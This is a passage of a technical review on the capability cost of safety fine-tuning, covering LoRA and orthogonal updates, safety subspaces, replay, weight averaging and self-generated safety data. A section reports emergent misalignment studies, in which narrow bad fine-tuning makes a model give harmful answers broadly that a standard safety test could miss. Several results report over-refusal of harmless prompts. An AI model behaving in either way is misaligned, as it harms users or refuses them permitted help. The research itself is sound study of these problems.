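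### What low overlap with the original weights shows

Mou and colleagues found low overlap between LoRA's safety update and W₀, which might seem to show that the model keeps safety in separate weight directions. The cosines between the eight strongest input directions of each were typically below 0.1 in the five attention and MLP matrices with the highest overlap.

As a rough baseline for Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. With 64 cosines per matrix, the largest across about 200 matrices would be about 0.06. LoRA's safety directions are therefore not much closer to the strongest directions of W₀ than random ones would be.

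The low overlap may be a result of how LoRA is initialized, not a property of safety. The input directions of LoRA's update BA are combinations of the rows of A, which usually start as random numbers. Because B starts at zero, the first training step does not change A, and a short run may leave A close to its starting values.

Results from training on other subjects count partly against this explanation. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA on 4,000 finance or 4,000 programming examples, the updates overlapped more with W₀ than the safety update did, and general ability fell further. So LoRA alone does not determine the amount of overlap. But how far A moves also depends on the data, and short, similar refusals may move it least.

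Even zero overlap with the largest singular directions would not show that other abilities are untouched, because a singular value measures how strongly a layer amplifies a direction, not how much an ability depends on it. In the two-by-two example, the strongest input direction of W is k, and the safety update usᵀ has no overlap with it. The update is harmless because the capability depends on k. If the capability depended on s instead, the overlap would still be zero, but the capability's output would change from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

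The overlap score also does not measure how strongly the update acts. When Mou and colleagues compared more directions than the LoRA rank, the similarity rose sharply, although the extra directions had singular values near zero and contributed almost nothing to the output. They also found that LoRA changed internal representations of harmless prompts less than full fine-tuning did, which is better evidence that LoRA left other functions unchanged.

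### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety has its own weight directions in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its released, aligned version and treated the strongest output directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They also fine-tuned base models on safe answers from BeaverTails to obtain an update more specific to safety.

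They then trained the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If the candidate subspace were specific to safety, it should contain more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. They found no such difference. For both updates, the share of the squared Frobenius norm inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces.

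Next, they kept only the part of each update inside the subspace and tested the resulting models. The table shows the results for the strongest quarter of the alignment directions and for a random set of the same size. Mathematics is the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Harmfulness is the average score, from 1 to 5 (most harmful), of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests.

| Model | Mathematics: aligned | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Whole update | Harmfulness: aligned | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
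|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 | 53 | 50 | 61 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 | 64 | 63 | 72 | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.50 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 81 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 21 | 17 | 36 | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 24 | 23 | 30 | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest alignment directions contribute to learning in general, because they amplify helpful and harmful training alike. Results from the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In those models, the strongest directions preserved about twice as much of the effect of both kinds of training as random directions did.

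In the three larger models, the strongest directions mattered more for harmful training than for mathematics training. Llama-2-7B kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness with the strongest directions and 10% with random ones. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The differences in mathematics are only a few points, so this is weak evidence that the directions are partly specific to safety, but it does not fit the claim that they amplify both kinds of training equally.

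The candidate subspaces are also imperfect. The weight difference between a base model and its aligned version reflects everything the developer trained it to do, not only safety. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that training raised the GSM8K score from 21% to 47%, so the strongest directions in the difference would reflect general learning even if safety had its own directions. The models trained only on safe answers avoided this problem but did not become very safe. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released aligned version scored 1.74.

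Ponkshe and colleagues also tried to remove harmful learning. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then deleted the part of the update along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematics scores fell together. Deleting these directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random ones, but hurt mathematics more. Deleting them one layer at a time did not separate the two effects, and neither did using a model made safe with DPO. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores stayed almost constant and refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so neither a general loss of capability nor over-refusal explains the results.

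### Overlap between helpful, harmful and safety updates

Safety might still have its own directions outside the candidate subspaces. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with a score called Mode Subspace Overlap:

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ are the k₁ strongest output directions of one update, where k₁ is the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share of the update's squared norm. Q₂ and k₂ are defined the same way for the other update. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an expected score of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

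Alignment training increases safety and harmful training reduces it, so if safety had a shared subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than random updates would, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the most similar pair in any layer of any model. The updates that overlapped most were mathematics and harmful in the aligned models, and mathematics and safety in the models trained only on safe answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of training use a "general learning subspace".

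Differences in training may explain part of the result for the aligned models. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same recipe, while the alignment update came from the developer's much larger training run. This explanation works less well for the models trained on safe answers, because Ponkshe and colleagues ran all of that training themselves.

More basically, the score is limited because it compares only output directions. In the two-by-two example, usᵀ and ukᵀ both write to u, so their MSO is 1, even though one acts only on the harmful input and the other only on the capability input. Null-space methods such as NSPO need separate input directions, which the score does not measure. NSPO made Qwen2.5-7B much safer with almost no capability loss, so shared output directions evidently do not prevent a well-targeted update.

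Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on mathematics prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts, using 5,000 prompts from each set. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. But two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmless prompts produce the activations (5, −1) and (4, −1), and harmful prompts produce (5, 1) and (4, 1). Both pairs span the whole plane, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them.

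Wang and colleagues make a theoretical argument for sparse autoencoders based on the fact that activations mix many concepts. This mixing could also cause such tests to miss a safety subspace. But Wang and colleagues assume that distinct safety features exist, so their argument cannot show that these features exist.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the stronger claim that such directions are specific to safety and stay fixed when the weights change. Their conclusion is a serious problem for defences that try to preserve safety through later fine-tuning. A developer who wants to protect a model's mathematical ability during one safety run does not need the directions to stay fixed, because a method such as OGPSA can recompute the protected directions during training.

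### Stable singular values and rotated singular vectors

Orthogonal fine-tuning preserves the singular values of W₀ exactly. This would matter most if ordinary fine-tuning reduced capabilities by changing those values.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv et al., 2025) tested this with full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game that requires combining four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. Llama's accuracy on the second test reached 17.5% early in supervised training, then fell to 9.0%, and recovered to 15.4% with reinforcement learning. In the attention matrices examined, the singular values changed by at most 0.005.

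The lost ability depended on the singular vectors instead. When Jin, Lv and colleagues restored the original vectors for the strongest 20% of singular values, or for the first quarter of the layers, they recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the changed rules. The accuracy of the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 16.2% to 10.6% when its singular vectors were replaced with those from supervised training, while Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

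Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller study in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. Restoring the singular values alone had a negligible effect, but in Llama, restoring either the strongest 768 or the weakest 1,024 singular vectors recovered performance under the changed rules. This is direct evidence that an ability can depend on weak singular directions, which Mou and colleagues' overlap measure leaves out.

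The reported size of the rotations is doubtful. For one MLP matrix, Jin, Lv and colleagues report angles that rise from 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest directions to 90 degrees for the weakest. These are principal angles, which compare whole subspaces and are sorted by size, so the rise does not show that strong directions rotated less. On the output side of that matrix, a smallest angle of 25 degrees would require an update at least 42% as large as the matrix, since sin 25° is 0.42, which is implausible at their learning rate of 0.000001. On the input side, the vectors span the whole space before and after training, so every angle should be zero. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports only small rotations of the strongest singular directions after reinforcement learning, including training on human feedback.

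Almost any small update changes the singular values very little, as the earlier calculation for random updates showed. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changes them less than a random update would. The paper scaled its measure so that an update spread evenly over all directions scores 1. Averages for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35, so the training showed no strong tendency to avoid changing singular values.

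However, supervised training sometimes changes the singular values. For the earlier supervised stage of the same model, Zhu and colleagues measured averages from 89 to 1,364. The change in singular values was about 32% as large as the whole update, compared with 2% for reinforcement learning. Heavier training may explain the difference from the card-game experiments, and safety fine-tuning is usually light.

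Fixing the singular values did not prevent learning. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with fixed singular values, it took 260 steps to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400. After 400 steps, it was 2.2 points ahead. Restoring the original singular values after ordinary reinforcement learning kept most of the gains. These experiments measured learning, so they do not show whether fixed singular values reduce forgetting.

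In the card game, Llama lost about half its accuracy under the changed rules while its singular values hardly moved. This suggests that keeping singular values fixed would not, on its own, do much to protect capabilities.

OFT also restricts an update by rotating only one side of the matrix. Zhu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the updates from two stages of reinforcement learning on a vision-language model. Keeping the original strongest subspace left 45% of the typical update unexplained on the output side and 42% on the input side, even when everything else could change freely. Keeping the singular values but changing the singular vectors on both sides left only 1.8% unexplained. If OFT does reduce forgetting, the cause is more likely its one-sided form or the small size of its rotations than its preservation of singular values.

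### Broad changes from a rank-one update

A low-rank update can still affect a model's behaviour on almost every subject. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Turner and colleagues produced this effect in 2025 with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad data developed similar misalignment directions.

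In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rank-one result on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a dataset of risky financial advice. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers. The share judged misaligned rose sharply. They saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT's harmful requests, so a standard safety test could have missed the change.

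A rank-one update uvᵀ can move a layer's output only along u, but it does so for every input that has a component along v, as in the two-by-two example. If most prompts have such a component and later layers use u to set the general character of an answer, the update changes answers on many subjects, and a rank-one safety update could make a model refuse almost everything.

Rank did not limit the strength of the update either. Rao and colleagues used a scaling factor α/r of 256, while Mou and colleagues used a factor of 2 (α = 16, r = 8) for their safety updates.

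Other findings about the misalignment are less reliable. Forty examples of safe financial advice seemed to reverse it, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had linked the onset of misalignment to sudden changes in the direction of the LoRA weights, but these changes did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

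In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) traced emergent misalignment to activation directions that exist before the bad training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers preceded by instructions that described the speaker as reckless or cautious, then took the main differences in activations. Four unrelated topics gave similar four-dimensional subspaces, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

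Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. It also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it did not separate that behaviour from the misalignment. Adding the subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

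Applying the same projection to the weight gradients barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The projection may have failed because a weight update can write to other directions, which later layers then convert into the removed one. The result comes from a single model, but it matters for projected safety training because it suggests that an activation direction that controls a behaviour does not necessarily identify the weight changes a developer needs to block.

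## Comparison with methods that leave the update's shape free

A developer can reduce the alignment tax without finding the right weight directions. Replay, KL penalties and weight averaging all let the update take any shape, and newer methods change the training text. A geometric constraint is worth using only if it works better than these methods or improves results when combined with them.

### Replay, KL penalties and weight averaging

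Replay mixes general examples into the alignment data, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's original kind of text when it trained InstructGPT. A KL penalty instead lowers the reward when the model's outputs drift. For an answer y to a prompt x, training then maximises

reward(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the answer, and λ sets the strength. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the models, which is zero only if they give every answer the same probability.

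Weight averaging takes place after training. If W₁ is the trained matrix and α is now a number between 0 and 1, the averaged matrix is

W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁ = W₀ + αΔW

Averaging therefore shrinks the update without changing its rank or directions.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared these remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. They trained it to be helpful and harmless by having it write 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the answer a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse. They varied each remedy's strength and plotted reward against retained ability. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and LoRA.

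The LoRA runs needed more capacity than refusal training seems to need. With LoRA on the MLP layers alone, only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward, whereas rank 1 was enough to train refusals in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments. LoRA's poor results compared with averaging may therefore not apply to narrow safety training.

Lin and colleagues tested replay by adding up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment text. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. Even the largest replay set had only about 0.1% of the original 1.2 trillion training tokens, so it may have contained little text relevant to some abilities. In separate PPO runs, stronger KL penalties reduced forgetting, but averaging kept more reward at the same level of retained ability.

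Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, that keeps only a fifth of the update, so little that 0.2 may be the original model's share instead. Averaging also does not always help. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging two models failed to reduce forgetting, which surprised the researchers.

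### Replay and averaging in safety training

Sun and colleagues used both remedies as baselines for OGPSA. For replay, they added 10,000 general examples to the 10,000 safety examples. Before safety training, Llama scored 56.59 on StrongREJECT and 67.28 on IFEval, and Qwen scored 44.83 and 64.33.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT: plain | StrongREJECT: averaged | StrongREJECT: replay | IFEval: plain | IFEval: averaged | IFEval: replay |
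|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 97.27 | 77.34 | 71.38 | 57.12 | 63.96 | 58.60 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.66 | 73.22 | 57.28 | 41.22 | 63.36 | 64.51 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 99.87 | 83.29 | 75.73 | 43.25 | 62.11 | 59.15 |
| Qwen, SFT | 90.48 | 66.65 | 70.38 | 57.30 | 61.74 | 53.42 |
| Qwen, DPO | 63.60 | 50.12 | 46.89 | 63.22 | 62.48 | 62.85 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 95.53 | 73.44 | 73.16 | 51.94 | 60.44 | 56.93 |

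Averaging recovered more capability than it gave up in safety. Excluding DPO on Qwen, where IFEval hardly fell, averaging recovered 63% to 85% of the IFEval loss and kept 40% to 62% of the StrongREJECT gain, which left the averaged models much less safe than the trained ones. OGPSA beat averaging on both tests in four of the six rows. This favours the geometric constraint, but the comparison includes only one averaged model per row, and a ratio closer to the trained model would have kept more of the safety gain.

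Replay sometimes cancelled the effect of safety training. After DPO with replay, Llama was hardly safer on StrongREJECT than before training, and it refused 15.4% of toxic WildChat requests, compared with 15.8% originally. Plain SFT processed 3.97 million tokens and SFT with replay processed 25.21 million, so safety examples made up only about a sixth of the text used in SFT with replay. A smaller share of general data might have weakened safety less.

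Mou and colleagues varied the share of general data in full fine-tuning by combining 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. More general data preserved more ability but made the models less safe, and no proportion avoided the trade-off. They also compared three sources of general data. Mixing in LIMA gave the safest models and the largest capability loss, while OpenOrca gave the least safe models and the smallest loss. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so its result may reflect the amount of general data as much as the kind.

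Mixing in general data weakened safety training more against some attacks than others. With 12,000 OpenOrca examples added, refusal SFT cut the success rate of SALAD-Bench attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.62% to 3.22%, but that of WildJailbreak attacks only from 18.30% to 15.30%. Safety data alone had reduced both to 0.05% or less. When general preference pairs were added to DPO, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.15% of the time, more often than before any safety training. Those pairs reward helpful answers, which may have taught the model to comply.

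General data does not reliably protect general ability either. In the table, adding replay to SFT lowered Qwen's IFEval score and reduced its GPQA score from 34.18 to 23.57. *CapTrack* (2026) compared post-training on legal text with post-training on a broad instruction dataset and found no consistent advantage for the broad data. The broad data slightly increased forgetting in mathematics and reasoning but made models less sensitive to prompt wording.

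### Training on text unlike the model's own

The source of the training text may matter more than its subject, which could explain these mixed results. Safety datasets usually contain answers written by another model or a person, and training a model to imitate them may shift it away from the way it already reasons.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with DGR, a method in which the model restates each chain of thought and answer in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite is too long or contains comments on the task, DGR uses the original text instead. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the main model in the Safety Tax study, on three datasets. The safety score is the average percentage of safe answers on three tests, and the reasoning score is the average across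 four benchmarks.

| Training data | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten | Safety: original text | Safety: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The R1-ACT result is the most convincing because rewriting doubled the reasoning score at the same level of safety. The update could still take any shape, so much of the capability loss in this experiment came from the data. But rewriting did not eliminate the loss, as every model still lost at least nine points.

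Xie and colleagues also trained on 600 DirectRefusal examples. As they increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, mathematics accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers became more similar to the original model's. In another experiment, training on 600 unmodified examples apparently gave 16.4% accuracy instead of 29.0%, so single runs seem to vary a lot.

Rewriting changes how well the text matches the model, but it also replaces DirectRefusal's fixed one-sentence thought with varied reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the reasoning from refusals in its own data lowered an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model's reasoning score from 67.57 to 64.1. Some of DGR's benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to keep reasoning.

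### Safety data from the same or a related model

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and used R1 itself as the teacher. They told R1 to refuse clearly harmful requests and kept 15,000 refusals, with their reasoning, as training data. On the 32-billion-weight model, the StrongREJECT harm score under one jailbreak fell from 0.61 to 0.10, while MATH-500 fell from 95.90 to 95.70 and AIME from 73.57 to 70.12. The average across four reasoning and programming tests fell by about one point.

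Over-refusal was much more serious. The 7-billion-weight model fully answered 90.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training and only 9.6% after. For the 32-billion-weight model, the figure fell from 94.0% to 79.2%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals slight, but it was not slight for the smaller models. All their training prompts were harmful, so the models were never trained to answer harmless ones. The low reasoning loss may be partly due to the learning rate, which was a tenth of the one Xie and colleagues used.

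ThinkSafe trains a model on its own answers to harmful and harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues prepend an instruction to refuse, and for harmless prompts they let the model answer normally. They remove unsafe answers with a moderation model, then train on the rest without the added instruction.

They justify this with a short calculation. Suppose the original model answers a prompt safely with probability p. For any training target r that contains only safe answers,

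KL(r ‖ π₀) = −ln p + KL(r ‖ π₀⁺)

where π₀⁺ is the original model's distribution with the unsafe answers removed and the rest scaled up. The first term is the unavoidable cost of becoming safe, about 1.6 if p is 0.2. The second is zero only if the training answers follow the model's own distribution of safe answers. The instruction to refuse shifts that distribution somewhat, so ThinkSafe only approximates the ideal on harmful prompts.

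The table shows two of their seven models. Reasoning is again an average of four benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest (%) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, before | 52.33 | 0.4 | 67.68 |
| DirectRefusal | 32.39 | 50.0 | 62.94 |
| STAR-1 | 21.26 | 12.0 | 64.51 |
| ThinkSafe | 27.08 | 1.6 | 67.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 35.05 | 0.4 | 76.08 |
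| DirectRefusal | 24.42 | 37.6 | 77.98 |
| STAR-1 | 24.42 | 6.8 | 78.59 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 1.2 | 78.42 |

ThinkSafe avoided heavy over-refusal on both models. Its reasoning advantage is less general, because no dataset in the table lowered reasoning performance on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model gave fewer harmful answers when trained on STAR-1 than when trained with ThinkSafe. The baselines also kept their own training settings, so the data were not the only difference.

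An experiment that swapped data between two small models is better evidence for the mismatch explanation. Lee and colleagues generated data with Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B in the same way, then trained each model on the other's answers. Both became worse at reasoning, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. Qwen ended well below the DeepSeek model's own score, so learning from a weaker reasoner does not fully explain the loss. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA in this experiment, so a low-rank update did not prevent a large loss when the data was a poor match for the model.

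Training on unfamiliar text does not always harm reasoning, however. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well, was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data. After training on STAR-1, its reasoning score was 65.02, about the same as the original 64.87.

### On-policy reinforcement learning

On-policy training goes further, because the model keeps generating new answers as its weights change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with many settings for each. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better, even without a KL penalty.

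Of the measurements tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task best predicted forgetting under both methods. In a small image-classification experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Every method produced full-rank updates, so low rank cannot be the reason that reinforcement learning forgot less.

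The image experiment also tested why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help because it favours solutions close to the model's existing behaviour, and well-chosen supervised data can have the same effect.

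Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference to forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially. This suggests that ThinkSafe, which generates its data only once, could also cause forgetting. It may have avoided this because it used LoRA and a learning rate one-tenth of the default in *Retaining by Doing*.

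None of these experiments trained models for safety, which requires large changes in behaviour on harmful prompts. In Niu and colleagues' safety experiments, on-policy data alone was not enough to preserve general ability, and null-space projection clearly helped.

On-policy training is also slow. Training Qwen3-0.6B took Lee and colleagues 21.3 hours with GRPO and 3.05 hours with ThinkSafe, including data generation. The GRPO model scored slightly higher on reasoning (45.7 against 43.97) but was less safe. Adding a KL penalty only on harmless prompts raised ThinkSafe's reasoning score to 45.5 and made the model safer. This penalty does not pull the model back towards its old answers to harmful requests.

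### Combining better data with a constrained update

NSPO combines on-policy data with projection, and ThinkSafe combines self-generated data with LoRA. But Lee and colleagues did not test ThinkSafe with full fine-tuning, so their results cannot show how much LoRA contributed.

Xie and colleagues came closest to separating the two effects. They trained s1.1-7B on original and rewritten DirectRefusal data, with full fine-tuning and with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model compressed to four bits per weight.

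| Update and data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Full, original text | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Full, rewritten text | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| QLoRA, original text | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| QLoRA, rewritten text | 59.2 | 98.7 |

With rewritten data, QLoRA was safer than full fine-tuning and kept 10.5 points more reasoning ability. This suggests that a low-rank update can add to the benefit of better data. But the QLoRA runs used a fifth of the learning rate and three times as many passes, so rank was not the only difference. The QLoRA run on the original text is also suspect because it matched the untrained model exactly on all three safety tests, although the same settings worked almost perfectly with rewritten text. A clean experiment would tune the learning rate for each of the four combinations of data and training method, compare them at equal safety, and count how many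 harmless prompts each model refused.

### Deployed models

Developers can also place restrictions outside the main weights, as Anthropic does with the classifiers that distinguish Claude Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5. These restrictions do not overwrite abilities stored in the weights, but they do not replace safety training, which may still reduce the capabilities of the shared weights (an alignment tax).

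There appears to be no published case of a developer using a low-rank or orthogonal safety update in a widely deployed commercial model. The nearest examples are research releases, such as the LoRA-trained ThinkSafe models that Lee and colleagues made public. Companies may use such updates without describing them, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence of how well the updates would work in practice.
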